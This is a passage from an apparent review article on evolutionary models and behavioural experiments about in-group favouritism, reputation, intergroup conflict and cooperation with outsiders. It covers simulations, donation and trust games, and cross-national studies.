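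They placed 1,000 individuals on a random network in which everyone has ten neighbours, and gave each one of two tags at random. Neighbours play the donation game repeatedly, with b = 3 and c = 1. From her own record, each player estimates the chance p that a partner cooperates when she cooperates, and the chance q that he does so when she defects:

p = (n_CC + 1)/(n_CC + n_CD + 2) and q = (n_DC + 1)/(n_DC + n_DD + 2),

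where n_CD, for example, counts the times she cooperated and he defected. She cooperates if pb − c > qb, or

(p − q)b > c.

This condition has the same form as rb > c, where r describes who meets whom, but p − q describes what a player has learned about a partner's responses.

At first p and q are both one half, so everyone defects. Each mutual defection lowers q. After five of them q is 1/7, p − q exceeds one third, and the player tries cooperating. If her partner has reached the same point, both cooperate, p rises, and they keep cooperating. Without the bias, cooperation settled at about 84% with both insiders and outsiders.

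Players with the bias keep a separate record for each insider but only one for all outsiders. Because they pool their experience with outsiders, they learn faster that defection does not benefit them, and cooperation with outsiders briefly rises above cooperation with insiders. Cooperation with outsiders then collapses, and only cooperation among insiders lasts.

A single defection can start the collapse. Suppose a player has seen five mutual defections with outsiders and now cooperates with one of them, who defects. Her p falls to 1/3, and p − q drops to 0.19. If the partner were an insider, she would defect only against him. Since he is an outsider, she also defects against her four or so other outsider neighbours. They then lower their opinion of her whole group and defect against its other members, who retaliate against the outsiders' group. An error can set this off, and players do the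 opposite of what they intend 1% of the time.

Selection plays no part in this learned favouritism, because players do not inherit strategies and newcomers start with random tags and no experience. Insiders are no more cooperative by nature than outsiders, and the bias lowers the payoffs of those who have it, whereas parochial individuals on the grid out-reproduce universal cooperators. Learned favouritism can appear within a few rounds between arbitrary groups, as it does in the laboratory, and should fade just as quickly if people begin to see outsiders as individuals. Inherited favouritism changes only over generations. However, the model assumes the perceptual bias and does not explain why people have it.

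Fu and colleagues expect more groups to strengthen favouritism, but in Montrey and Shultz's simulations more groups weakened it, because each outgroup then included fewer of a player's neighbours and a breakdown spread less far. With 20 groups, having fewer neighbours reduced favouritism further. With two groups, favouritism remained strong even when everyone had only three neighbours. A higher b/c also reduced favouritism, mainly by raising cooperation with outsiders.

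### When universal cooperators win

Parochialism can also lose on the grid itself. In the models above, offspring have one parent, so helping outsiders never leads to having offspring with them. Mouri and Shultz (2015) introduced mating in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*. Four groups begin in separate quarters of a grid on which everyone has up to eight neighbours. After playing the donation game, individuals pair up with random neighbours, and a pair can mate only if at least one is willing to help the other. The offspring inherits two rules, one for treating insiders and one for treating outsiders, each from a randomly chosen parent.

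The researchers tried three ways of labelling the offspring of mixed couples:

| Label of mixed offspring | Most common strategy |
|---|---|
| The tag of one parent, picked at random | Helping everyone if c/b is below 0.4, otherwise parochialism |
| A new group for those with the same mixed ancestry | Helping everyone if c/b is below 0.4, otherwise parochialism |
| Membership of both parents' groups | Parochialism, except at the two highest costs, where defection wins |

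With b = 3 and c = 1, c/b is 0.33, so universal cooperators win under the first two schemes. The third scheme differs less than it appears to, because borders between groups almost disappear as everyone comes to share some ancestry, and parochial individuals with no outsiders around them behave just like universal cooperators.

Universal cooperators become dominant because their willingness to help outsiders gives them more potential mates. Two parochial neighbours from different groups cannot have offspring together, but a universal cooperator can mate with anyone. Mouri and Shultz confirmed this with three controls, which replaced mating with cloning, restricted mating to within groups, or made mating random regardless of willingness to help. Universal cooperators did not become dominant in any of them, whatever the cost of helping.

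The model therefore adds a reward for helping outsiders that the donation game lacks, and its result depends on mating and cooperation being as closely linked as the rule assumes. Even when universal cooperators win, the population may not cooperate as much as it could. Across the four conditions, cooperation was highest when individuals could mate only within their own group.

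## Does in-group favouritism need reputation or conflict between groups?

Most of the models above explain in-group favouritism by inheritance or imitation. These explanations fit large groups of strangers poorly. Two others rely less on inheritance or imitation. People may help insiders to protect a reputation that matters mainly within their group, or groups whose members help one another may win conflicts with other groups.

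### Helping for the sake of reputation

In indirect reciprocity, people help someone who may never return the favour, and others reward them for it later. The usual model is a one-sided donation game, in which a random donor decides whether to help a random recipient. Observers then label the donor good or bad according to a rule called a social norm. Under the four best-known norms, helping a good recipient earns a good label and refusing one earns a bad label. They differ in how they treat donors who meet a bad recipient:

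| Norm | Label for helping a bad recipient | Label for refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) adds groups to this model. People know the personal reputation of each member of their own group, but judge all members of another group by a single group reputation. A share θ of interactions takes place within groups. Observers may use different norms for judging how an insider treats insiders, how an insider treats outsiders, and how members of another group treat people outside it.

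Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of norms and behaviour. Leaving aside those in which nobody gains anything, 588 combinations could resist individual mutants, and all of them required

θb > c.

Suppose everyone helps everyone, and one person stops helping. He saves c whenever he is the donor. Members of his own group stop helping him, but outsiders continue because they see only his group's reputation, which one person cannot change. He therefore loses b only when the donor is from his own group, which happens in a share θ of cases. Stopping leaves him worse off only if θb > c, so with b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of interactions must be within groups for universal helping to be stable.

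Among the combinations that also resist groups of mutants, those in which insiders always help one another lead to three outcomes. The payoffs below are for b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 0.7.

| Outcome | How insiders judge a member who deals with outsiders | How outsiders judge the group | Help for outsiders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperation | Simple standing, stern judging or shunning | Simple standing or stern judging | Always | 2 |
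| Partial favouritism | Simple standing or stern judging | Image scoring or shunning | Half the time | 1.7 |
| Full favouritism | Any norm that approves of refusing them | Any norm | Never | 1.4 |

Full favouritism therefore depends on a double standard, in which a person loses her good reputation for refusing to help an insider but not for refusing to help an outsider. If insiders apply the same norm to both cases, full favouritism is no longer stable. If everyone uses one norm for all three judgements, only universal cooperation is stable, and only under simple standing or stern judging.

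For any given set of norms, at most one cooperative way of behaving is stable. Urging people to help outsiders would therefore fail unless their own group also began to disapprove of refusing to help outsiders. Full favouritism accounts for 240 of the 270 combinations behind the table, but it is not necessarily the most likely outcome, because Masuda did not model how norms arise or spread.

An earlier experiment in Papua New Guinea, by Bernhard and others, partly fits the idea of a double standard. People punished members of their own group more for treating another member badly than for treating an outsider badly. But the main finding was that people punish more when the victim belongs to their own group, and the observers in Masuda's model ignore whether they share a group with the victim.

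### Favouritism without a double standard

Nakamura and Masuda showed that a double standard is not necessary if groups don't share information. In their model, each group keeps its own record of everybody's reputation, including that of outsiders. Everyone uses the same norm and helps anyone whom their group's record lists as good, without looking at group membership. Observers occasionally enter the wrong label. With ten groups, θ = 0.7 and errors in 1% of cases, their formulas give:

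| Norm | Help for insiders | Help for outsiders | b/c at which cooperation is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 99% | 98% | 1 to 3.3 |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% | above 1.4 |

Image scoring is unstable, because a donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad label herself.

The bias under stern judging is large because disagreements between groups spread. Suppose the reds' observer mistakenly labels Ben bad, while the blues label him good. When a red refuses to help Ben, the blues label that red bad. When a blue then refuses to help that red, the reds label the blue bad. Helping can spread the disagreement too, since a blue who helps Ben looks bad to the reds. A donor looks good to another group only if the two groups agree about the recipient, and in the long run each group labels outsiders good or bad at random, with equal probability. Under simple standing, anyone who helps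 gets a good label, so most disagreements soon disappear.

That leniency also explains why simple standing fails when b/c is too high. Someone who helps everybody keeps a good reputation even in groups whose records differ from her own group's. If b is large, the extra help she receives from outsiders outweighs the help she gives to bad recipients, so indiscriminate helpers spread.

Nobody in this model prefers insiders, yet under stern judging x_in is 0.99 and x_out is 0.5. An observer could easily mistake this gap for a dislike of outsiders. To remedy it, groups would need to compare their records, whereas remedying a double standard would require them to change their norms.

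### Prejudice as an evolving trait

In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, Whitaker and colleagues simulate 100 agents and let the strength of their double standard, called prejudice, evolve between 0 and 1. An agent's group consists of agents with the same prejudice and the same fixed trait. Reputations range from −5 to 5. The most successful agents help anyone whose reputation is at least as good as their own, but they first multiply an outsider's reputation by one minus their prejudice. For example, an agent with a reputation of 3 and a prejudice of 0.5 refuses to help an outsider with a reputation of 4, because it counts that reputation as 2. Other members of its group apply the same discount, so they consider the refusal justified.

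The agents began without prejudice, but within 10,000 generations many had become prejudiced, and most interacted with insiders and imitated them. Prejudice spread because prejudiced agents avoided helping outsiders who might not help in return. In runs where the amount of mixing between groups was fixed, average prejudice was low only if more than about 80% of interactions were with outsiders. It also fell when agents imitated successful members of the whole population. With two traits, prejudice was more common when the population was split 90 to 10 than when it was split equally, because a successful prejudiced agent finds imitators more quickly in a small group.

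The benefit of helping is only about 1.4 times its cost in these simulations, and Whitaker and colleagues report that lowering the cost leads to less prejudice. The discount also makes outsiders with bad reputations look better, since halving −4 gives −2. Prejudiced agents can only withhold help.

### War and parochial altruism

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models individuals who can attack other groups. Altruism and parochialism are separate inherited traits. Altruists give up some of their own payoff to produce a good that their whole group shares. Parochials are hostile to other groups, which is a stronger sense of "parochial" than in the models above, where it means helping only insiders. Only parochial altruists, who have both traits, fight.

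Each trait lowers the payoff of the person who has it. An altruist gives up 0.01 in payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02, which 26 people share. A parochial person misses out on the gains that tolerant people make from peaceful dealings with other groups.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, set out the simulation step by step. There are 20 groups of 26 people, and in every generation each group meets another:

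1. The encounter is hostile with probability 1 − t₁t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups.
2. A hostile encounter becomes a war with probability Δ, the difference between the groups' shares of fighters.
3. The group with more fighters wins with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Otherwise the war is a draw.
4. In the main simulations, 14% of the fighters on both sides die, as does a share 2.5Δ of the remaining members of a losing group. Children of the winners replace the dead.
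5. The groups produce their shared good and reproduce, and a quarter of each group then migrates.

Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another are fighters, and everyone else is tolerant. An encounter between the two groups is hostile 90% of the time, and 30% of hostile encounters lead to war. The stronger group wins 65% of these wars and then kills three quarters of the losing group's remaining members. Two groups with equal shares of fighters never go to war.

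Over the long run, the simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| People with both traits | 4% | about 67% |
| Encounters that are hostile | 24% | about 75% |

Within a group, fighters always do worse than they would as any other type, even allowing for their effect on the group's chance of victory. They persist because groups with many fighters tend to win wars against groups with few, and the winners' children take over the losers' territory. Neither trait could spread alone. Groups differ less when they are larger or migration is more common, which reduces both war and the number of fighters.

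In the model's warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles cite for early humans, so the explanation does not require implausibly frequent killing. The frequency of war also evolves in this model, whereas in earlier models fighting between groups was an assumption. However, the close link between altruism and hostility is partly assumed, because only people with both traits can fight in the model. Choi and Bowles also acknowledge that they have no evidence that genes for these traits exist.

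### Altruism and spite from a single contest

Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, obtained both favouritism and spite in a model where winners do not replace losers. Two groups of n people each compete for a prize worth Q to each member of the winning group. Each person chooses how much effort to make, which reduces their own payoff by the same amount, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

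People who cared only about their own payoffs would each put in an effort of Q/(4n). In a small population, however, evolutionary success depends on doing better than others. A person's extra effort raises the expected payoff of each of the n − 1 fellow insiders and lowers that of each of the n outsiders by the same amount. Because there is one more outsider than fellow insiders, extra effort slightly lowers the average payoff of everyone else. The evolutionarily stable effort is therefore a little higher, at Q/(4n − 2).

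Now suppose that people care about others. They give each insider's payoff a weight of a, for altruism, and each outsider's payoff a weight of −s, for spite. They will choose the stable effort if

(n − 1)a + ns = 1/(2n − 1).

With groups of five, the weights on altruism (a) and spite (s) must satisfy 4a + 5s = 1/9. Altruism alone (a = 0.028), spite alone (s = 0.022) or half of each amount will do. The two attitudes are substitutes, because someone with more of both would put in too much effort. Both weights become negligible in large groups. With 50 people on each side, neither can exceed about 0.0002.

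Altruism towards insiders and spite towards outsiders can thus be stable together, but selection in this model acts only on effort, so it does not favour one motive over another when both produce the same effort. Konrad and Morath consider only values of a and s that are zero or positive. Without that restriction, a = −1/9 and s = 1/9 would also satisfy the condition for groups of five, and people with those values would be equally spiteful towards insiders and outsiders.

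### Repeated dealings and group competition together

Choi and Bowles's altruists help whether or not anyone helps them in return. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, asked what happens when people can reciprocate, when groups compete, and when both happen. Two players take turns giving each other any part of an endowment, and each gift doubles in value. A strategy is an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift.

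Repeated interactions alone did not sustain cooperation. Populations often evolved generous opening gifts and "escalating" players, who give back more than they received. But when everybody already gives almost everything, the strength of escalation hardly matters, so it drifts at random. Some of the resulting populations are vulnerable to "ambiguous" players, who answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. These players spread, then lose out to players who always give back less than they received, and cooperation collapses. Cooperation lasted only when the model excluded ambiguous strategies. Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Players could not leave a bad partner, because each pair played a fixed number of rounds. In simulations by Graser and colleagues, the option to leave increased cooperation.

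When each pair played only one round, competition between groups worked only if few people migrated, small differences in resources strongly affected which group won, and people migrated before playing, so that their gains stayed with the group they had played in.

Combining repeated interactions with group competition often produced much more cooperation among insiders than the sum of their separate effects. Repeated interactions make cooperation possible, and group competition protects it from ambiguous players. This happened even though only 4–7% of the variation in strategies was between groups (F of at most 0.07). If that were the only source of assortment, a gift would need to be worth at least 14 times its cost for cooperation to evolve, whereas here it is worth twice its cost.

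Masuda had suggested a similar role for group competition in reputation-based cooperation. If competition eliminates defector-invaded groups faster than new defectors appear, cooperation could survive even where θb is below c. He argued this from the relative speed of the two processes and did not simulate it.

In the combined simulations, people made small opening gifts to outsiders and gave back less than they received. This was partly because dealings with outsiders hardly affected success, so selection on how people treated outsiders was weak. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka people of Papua New Guinea, who played a single round of a similar game. The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high for an insider as for an outsider. Second movers tended to return more than they had received if their partner was an insider, and less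 if their partner was an outsider.

Of the three scenarios, only the combined one reliably predicts this behaviour, but the experiment did not test other explanations. For example, a local norm that approves of generosity to insiders and caution towards outsiders could lead to the same behaviour without any history of group competition.

### Do people who favour insiders also harm outsiders?

*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) found that people competed more with insiders than with outsiders. Romano, Gross and De Dreu had predicted the opposite, as one might expect if helping insiders and fighting outsiders evolved together. They studied 12,863 people in 51 countries, using a contest between an attacker and a defender who each start with 10 units of money. Both secretly decide how much to spend, and neither gets this money back. If the attacker spends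 more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has kept. Otherwise, both keep what they have left.

People spent about 0.35 units more when attacking compatriots than when attacking foreigners or strangers of unknown nationality, and about 0.28 units more when defending against them. The difference was in the same direction in all 51 countries. Biologists call a similar pattern in other animals the nasty neighbour effect. Among 552 Kenyans from several ethnic groups, the effect was clear only for defence, and it did not depend on whether the two groups had a history of violence.

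A study of 400 people in Britain compared this behaviour with favouritism in a trust game. In that game, one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. People sent and returned more to compatriots than to foreigners, but they also attacked compatriots more. The two tendencies were unrelated across individuals. People who identified strongly with their country favoured compatriots more in the trust game, whereas those who felt they competed with compatriots for scarce resources attacked them more.

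In another experiment, with artificial groups, people attacked lower-earning insiders more harshly than lower-earning outsiders, but among higher earners they attacked outsiders more harshly. This fits the idea that people compete with insiders to protect their position in the group. However, a bonus for the highest earner in each group had no effect, although it should have intensified that competition.

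The nasty neighbour effect is small. People spent more against insiders than against outsiders, but they were no more likely to spend something. The attackers also stood to gain money, so their behaviour is evidence of competition and not necessarily of spite. The results do not directly test Choi and Bowles's theory, in which fighters take risks for their group, because these contests were between individuals and a victory brought the winner's group nothing. They do count against using a person's generosity to insiders as a measure of hostility to outsiders. Abbink and Harris's artificial groups support the same conclusion, because they showed favouritism without hostility.

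Favouritism can evolve without reputation or conflict, but only while inheritance or imitation links group membership to behaviour. Examples include the set model of Fu and colleagues, Hammond and Axelrod's grid model and several tag models that Masuda lists. Reputation makes that link unnecessary, because even a selfish person gains by helping insiders who will hear about it. Conflict still has an effect only if groups differ, but it makes small differences matter more, because a losing group can disappear in a single generation.

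### When cooperation extends past the group

Reputation can also extend cooperation to outsiders, if people interact with them enough. In *The evolution of universal cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) let each person pay 1 to add either 2 to a fund that only their own group shares, or 3 to a fund that both groups share. Either way, the contributor gets back less than 1. Each person then meets a partner, learns what the partner contributed, and can pay 1 to help them. As before, θ is the chance that the partner is an insider.

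The simulated population has three types. Universalists contribute to the common fund and help other universalists, parochial cooperators contribute to their group's fund and help insiders who do the same, and free-riders do neither. If partners are always insiders (θ = 1), parochial cooperators usually win, because they keep their own group's fund to themselves and still receive a share of whatever the other group puts into the common fund. If half of all partners are outsiders (θ = 0.5), universalists can get help from both groups, but parochial cooperators only from their own. Universalists then do better than the parochial cooperators in a group if there are more universalists across both groups than parochial cooperators in that group.

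However, more contact between groups does not always help. At θ = 0.5, universalists do better than free-riders only if their share of the population exceeds 1/(b − 1), where b is the benefit of being helped. This threshold is 17% when b is 7 and 67% when b is 2.5. When b is 2.5, free-riders take over if the groups mix freely, but parochial cooperation can survive if they don't. A group may therefore have good reason to limit contact with outsiders when the benefit of being helped is small.

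Gross and colleagues tested the model with 336 people, who played 20 rounds in pairs of four-person groups, with b = 3. Their statistical model gives these probabilities of each choice:

| | Partners always insiders | Half of partners outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to the common fund | 52% | 73% |
| Contributing to the group's fund | 37% | 20% |

The amount of free-riding did not differ between the two conditions. Participants' decisions about whom to help explain the shift. When they met only insiders, they helped both kinds of contributor about equally often, but when they also met outsiders, they favoured those who had contributed to the common fund. Even when participants met only insiders, about half of all choices were universal, far more than in the simulations. People who were more prosocial made universal choices more often in both conditions, so reciprocity was not the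 only reason for these choices.

Contact between groups has a different effect here than in Masuda's model, where all cooperation fails if too few interactions are within groups. The difference is probably due to what players know about each other. In Masuda's model, outsiders see only a group's reputation, so a defector loses nothing when dealing with them. Gross's participants saw what each partner had done and could refuse to help a free-rider from either group.

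The simulations also assume that people can recognise contributors who never help anyone. If they can't, these contributors do better than those who help, and their spread allows free-riders to spread too.

In further simulations, universal cooperation was more common when groups were larger and less common when the same population was divided into more groups. But dividing the population also allowed cooperation within groups to survive when helping brought smaller benefits.

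## Do people and language-model agents behave as the models assume?

Experimenters can estimate x_in and x_out, the chances of helping an insider and an outsider, by sorting people into groups and letting them share money. They usually find a gap between the two, but its size varies widely with the experiment's design. Part of the gap seems to come from what people expect their partners to do, which makes no difference in most of the models.

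### The size of the bias

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, assigned 1,850 people to minimal groups, which have no history or significance outside the experiment, based on their answers in a colour-identification task. To make the groups matter more, they had each participant compete for a bonus against someone from the other group. Participants then made 80 decisions about splitting money with another person. In the 58 decisions analysed, each participant could either take the most money or give up a little so that the other person gained more than the participant lost, as in the donation game.

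Participants favoured insiders in every country studied. The odds of choosing the generous option were 4.57 times as high when the other person was an insider. In a statistical model that includes country characteristics, a typical participant chooses it about 57% of the time with insiders and 22% with outsiders. The average gap across all participants is smaller because their overall generosity varied widely.

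These percentages are hard to compare with a model's predicted x_in and x_out, because both would fall if generosity cost more. The odds ratio also depends on the design. In a similar experiment, *Prosocial Preferences Condition Decision Effort and Ingroup Biased Generosity in Intergroup Decision-Making*, it was 27 for decisions in which participants had looked at the partner's group, which would turn 22% into 88%. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, who tracked eye movements through participants' webcams, also found that people sometimes decided without looking at the partner's group. In most of the models, everyone recognises every partner's group automatically.

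The differences between countries only partly fit the idea that insecurity makes people favour their own group. Favouritism was stronger where governments were less effective, as Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup had predicted. But it was also stronger in more religious and more individualistic countries, where they had predicted it would be weaker. They count disease as support for the insecurity hypothesis, but their estimates show less favouritism where the historic burden of disease was higher. With data from only 20 countries, none of these explanations is well established.

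More prosocial people discriminated more in most of the 20 countries. By contrast, *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism' revealing no connection between individual 'altruism' and individual 'parochialism'* used public goods and trust games and found that bias towards insiders did not vary with generosity towards them. Part of the link in the 20-country data may be arithmetic, because someone who gives almost nothing to anybody has little room to favour insiders.

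Averages also hide people who cooperate less with their own group. Romano and colleagues reanalysed data on 18,411 people in 42 societies and found that 48% cooperated more with compatriots than with others, 32% cooperated less with compatriots, and 20% did not discriminate. Some of the 32% may reflect chance variation in people's choices, but it is a large share compared with the 2% of Hammond and Axelrod's simulated population that helped only outsiders.

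People also do not treat all outsiders alike. In a study of 25 nations, summarised in the University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026), people were more prosocial towards nationalities whose culture and national stereotype were closer to their own. Models in which help declines gradually with the distance between tags fit this better than models with only two categories.

### What people expect of insiders

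A selfish player in the donation game defects whatever she expects her partner to do. In a stag hunt, expectations matter, because cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, studied 287 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each player would receive 200 yen if both cooperated. A player who did not cooperate would receive 100 yen whatever the partner did, and one who cooperated alone would receive nothing. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

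After asking participants to choose between paintings, the researchers told everyone that they belonged to the "Klee group". Each person then made a decision about a fellow member, a member of the "Kandinsky group", and a stranger whose group they did not know:

| Partner | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 78% | 81% |
| Unclassified stranger | 71% | 71% |
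| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

If outsiders cooperated 66% of the time, cooperating with them would earn 132 yen on average, compared with a guaranteed 100 yen for refusing. The third of participants who refused therefore either underestimated how often outsiders would cooperate or were unwilling to take the risk.

Participants who expected more cooperation from insiders than from outsiders were far more likely to favour insiders. The researchers separately measured how much more participants valued an insider's payoff than an outsider's, and this did not predict favouritism. These results support the theory that people treat their group as a system of indirect reciprocity. But participants stated their expectations after making their choices, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

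An older experiment by Jin and Yamagishi, which Imagawa and colleagues describe, is harder to reconcile with simple tag-based helping. People playing a prisoner's dilemma favoured insiders only if the partner also knew that they shared a group. Someone with an inherited rule of helping everyone with the right tag would help whether or not the partner knew, so the result fits better with people who expect insiders to cooperate with one another or who worry about their reputation among them.

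The same theory predicts that people treat outsiders like unclassified strangers, since neither belongs to the system of reciprocity. Imagawa and colleagues found that cooperation was five percentage points lower with outsiders than with unclassified strangers. They warn that this difference may be due to chance, because earlier experiments rarely found one.

Expectations also mattered in the two experiments of *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*. Favouritism grew over 20 rounds, mainly because of a change in groups after round 10, and changes in expectations accounted for that effect. People showed no sign of a generalisation bias when learning from good or bad experiences. This gives little support to Montrey and Shultz's model, in which favouritism arises because people judge all outsiders by their experience with a few.

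### Choosing partners or treating them differently

Experiments that assign partners show how people treat insiders and outsiders, but not whom they would choose as partners. This limitation is central to a recent dispute. In *Reply to Xiao and Imada*, Otten (2026) defends his earlier analysis of six datasets covering 121 societies, which found that people who are prosocial towards insiders tend to be prosocial towards outsiders too, though somewhat less so. He argues that generosity to insiders goes together with hostility to outsiders mainly when one group's gain is the other's loss.

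Otten's correlation is a problem for models that treat x_in and x_out as separate traits. In the model of Fu and colleagues, mutation sets the two probabilities independently, and weak selection creates almost no link between them. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, about 15% of those who helped insiders also helped outsiders, compared with 18% of those who did not help insiders. People seem to have a general level of generosity, which they adjust for the partner's group. However, some of Otten's datasets rely on self-reports, and people who describe themselves favourably may do so on both questions.

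Xiao and Imada (2026), in *The co-occurrence of ingroup and outgroup prosociality requires cross-group partner choice*, accept the correlation but doubt that it matters much in practice. People who avoid outsiders have few chances to help them, even if they are willing to. Xiao and Imada cite two experiments that measured both whether people chose to interact with outsiders and whether they chose to help them.

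In *Identity, homophily and in-group bias*, Currarini and Mengel (2016) randomly assigned participants in Maastricht to a red or a blue group. In one treatment, with 73 people, they assigned partners at random. In another, with 67 people, participants could bid between 0 and 100 units of money for a partner from the group they preferred. The bid was also the percentage chance that they would get such a partner and pay for it. Otherwise, their partner was random.

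About 45% of participants bid for an insider, 10% bid for an outsider, and the rest bid nothing. Those who bid for an insider offered 29 units on average, or about 6 euro cents. The best bid under these rules is a quarter of what the preferred partner is worth to the bidder, so an insider was worth perhaps 23 cents to them. Both amounts are small compared with average earnings of €13.40.

Partners then played eight short games. In some, a player could punish an unkind move or reward a kind one. A third treatment did not mention groups. The next table shows how often players punished and rewarded, with the figures for rewards taken from the two games in which a reward increased inequality.

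| | Towards insiders | No groups | Towards outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing, random partners | 18% | 26% | 58% |
| Rewarding, random partners | 43% | 30% | 8% |
| Punishing, bidding for partners | 33% | not tested | 21% |
| Rewarding, bidding for partners | 37% | not tested | 24% |

With random partners, people clearly favoured insiders. When they could bid for partners, no robust bias remained, and they punished insiders slightly more than outsiders. Currarini and Mengel attribute the change mainly to harsher punishment of insiders, but their averages show a larger change in the treatment of outsiders, whom players punished 58% of the time with random partners and 21% when they could bid.

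Under bidding, people who wanted to be matched with insiders were more likely to be, so the groups being compared differ in their preferences. Currarini and Mengel show that this sorting cannot explain the whole change, because people with every kind of preference punished outsiders less than players with random partners did. But only 40 people in each treatment made these decisions, or about 20 per kind of partner. The change in punishment is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller change in rewards could easily be due to chance.

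When the later games left no room for favouritism, participants bid about as much for insiders as before, so they did not seem to be seeking better treatment. They bid more only when a shared group could help them coordinate. People who disliked risk bid more for insiders (a correlation of 0.36), and an online survey of 42 people found a similar relationship. Perhaps people find insiders more predictable. The homophily models described above leave out this motive, because their individuals respond to average payoffs and not to uncertainty.

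In the other experiment, Baldassarri, Gereke and Schaub (2024, *Prosociality Beyond In-Group Boundaries*) recruited 558 native Italians and 332 Filipino and Moroccan immigrants from ethnically mixed neighbourhoods of Milan. Participants first split €10 once with someone of their own origin and once with someone of another origin. Italians and both immigrant groups gave about €3.70 on average, with similar amounts going to insiders and outsiders. Among Italians, 57% gave both recipients the same amount, and the rest were split almost evenly between favouring Italians and favouring immigrants.

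The Italians also played the sender in a trust game. Half of them were assigned a partner, and they sent as much to immigrants as to Italians. The other half chose between two partners. Being an immigrant lowered a person's chance of being chosen by about 8 percentage points, whereas having a job or volunteering raised it by about 20. Those who chose an Italian sent somewhat more money than those who chose an immigrant, but the difference was borderline statistically significant.

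In a third task, participants picked someone to solve a logic puzzle, and both would earn €6 if both got it right. Participants chose immigrant teachers more often than Italians who liked watching television, but 12 percentage points less often than Italian teachers. Immigrant participants also preferred Italian teachers to immigrant ones, which a general preference for one's own group cannot explain. They may have assumed that Italians would do better, or been used to dealing with Italians in professional settings.

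In both experiments, people preferred to meet insiders, but the results differ on whether they then favoured them. In Maastricht, people showed a strong bias when partners were assigned, but not when they had a say in whom they met. In Milan, they showed no bias with assigned partners, but may have shown one when they had a say. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in Maastricht knew only their partner's colour, whereas those in Milan knew the partner's age, birthplace and, in the trust game, job or hobby. Baldassarri and colleagues also chose neighbourhoods where people met immigrants regularly, so their results may not hold in less diverse places.

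The Milan results resemble Takesue's avoidance model. But Takesue's agents avoid outsiders because partnerships with them are shorter, and the interactions in Milan lasted only one round, so the preference for Italians must have had another cause.

Otten replies that people often cannot avoid outsiders at work, at school or in public places, and that positive contact can make them more willing to meet outsiders later. He is right that people can be generous to both groups without choosing their partners, since experimenters assigned the partners in his data. But the help outsiders receive depends on how often people meet them as well as how people treat them, so Xiao and Imada are right that his correlation cannot show how much help crosses group boundaries. Employers' hiring choices, for example, can greatly reduce contact. Baldassarri and colleagues cite a review of more than 700 hiring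 tests in which minority applicants had to send about 1.6 times as many applications as majority applicants to get an interview.

The evidence on whether contact changes preferences is less clear. In Milan, Italians with at least two immigrant friends gave immigrants about €0.50 more than they gave Italians, but generous people may be more likely to make such friends. In the Czech classrooms described earlier, the preference for friends of the same gender was stronger where the other gender was more numerous.

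### When groups or meetings are fluid

Fu and colleagues' evidence that group identities can change within months comes from *Dynamic remodeling of in-group bias during the 2008 presidential election* (Rand, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2009). The researchers recruited 395 Democrats in public places in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each participant divided $6 with an anonymous supporter of either Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton, and the researchers doubled whatever the participant gave away. Different people took part in June (just after Clinton conceded), in August, and in early September (after the party convention).

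Only men showed a significant bias. Before the convention, male Obama supporters gave $3.18 to fellow supporters and $1.88 to Clinton supporters. Male Clinton supporters gave $2.92 to fellow supporters and $0.77 to Obama supporters. The bias persisted in August, two months after the contest had ended, but was no longer significant in September. The convention may have caused the change, though the Republicans had also announced Sarah Palin as their vice-presidential candidate in the meantime.

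The bias disappeared because men gave less to supporters of their own candidate, while their gifts to the other side hardly changed. This suggests that the rivalry had increased generosity within each camp. In Fu and colleagues' model, by contrast, bias comes more from withholding help from outsiders than from giving insiders extra help. The Maastricht experiment fits the model better, because behaviour without groups was closer to the treatment of insiders than of outsiders. These comparisons are only rough, because the model measures both the extra help and the withheld help against the random behaviour that mutation produces.

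Rand and colleagues think the rise and fall in generosity is more consistent with favouritism originating in conflict between groups than in reciprocity. But behaviour during one election is weak evidence about evolutionary origins. The experiment also does not test Fu's prediction that favouritism peaks when individuals change groups at an intermediate rate, because it did not compare populations with different rates.

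Who meets whom can also become more fluid while the groups stay fixed. Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025), in *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, studied 366 people in pairs of three-person groups. They played 20 rounds of a game like the one in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, with a fund for each group and a common fund. The group fund multiplied contributions by 1.5 and the common fund by 1.8. In a reward stage after this, participants could pay 1 token to give the person they met 3 tokens.

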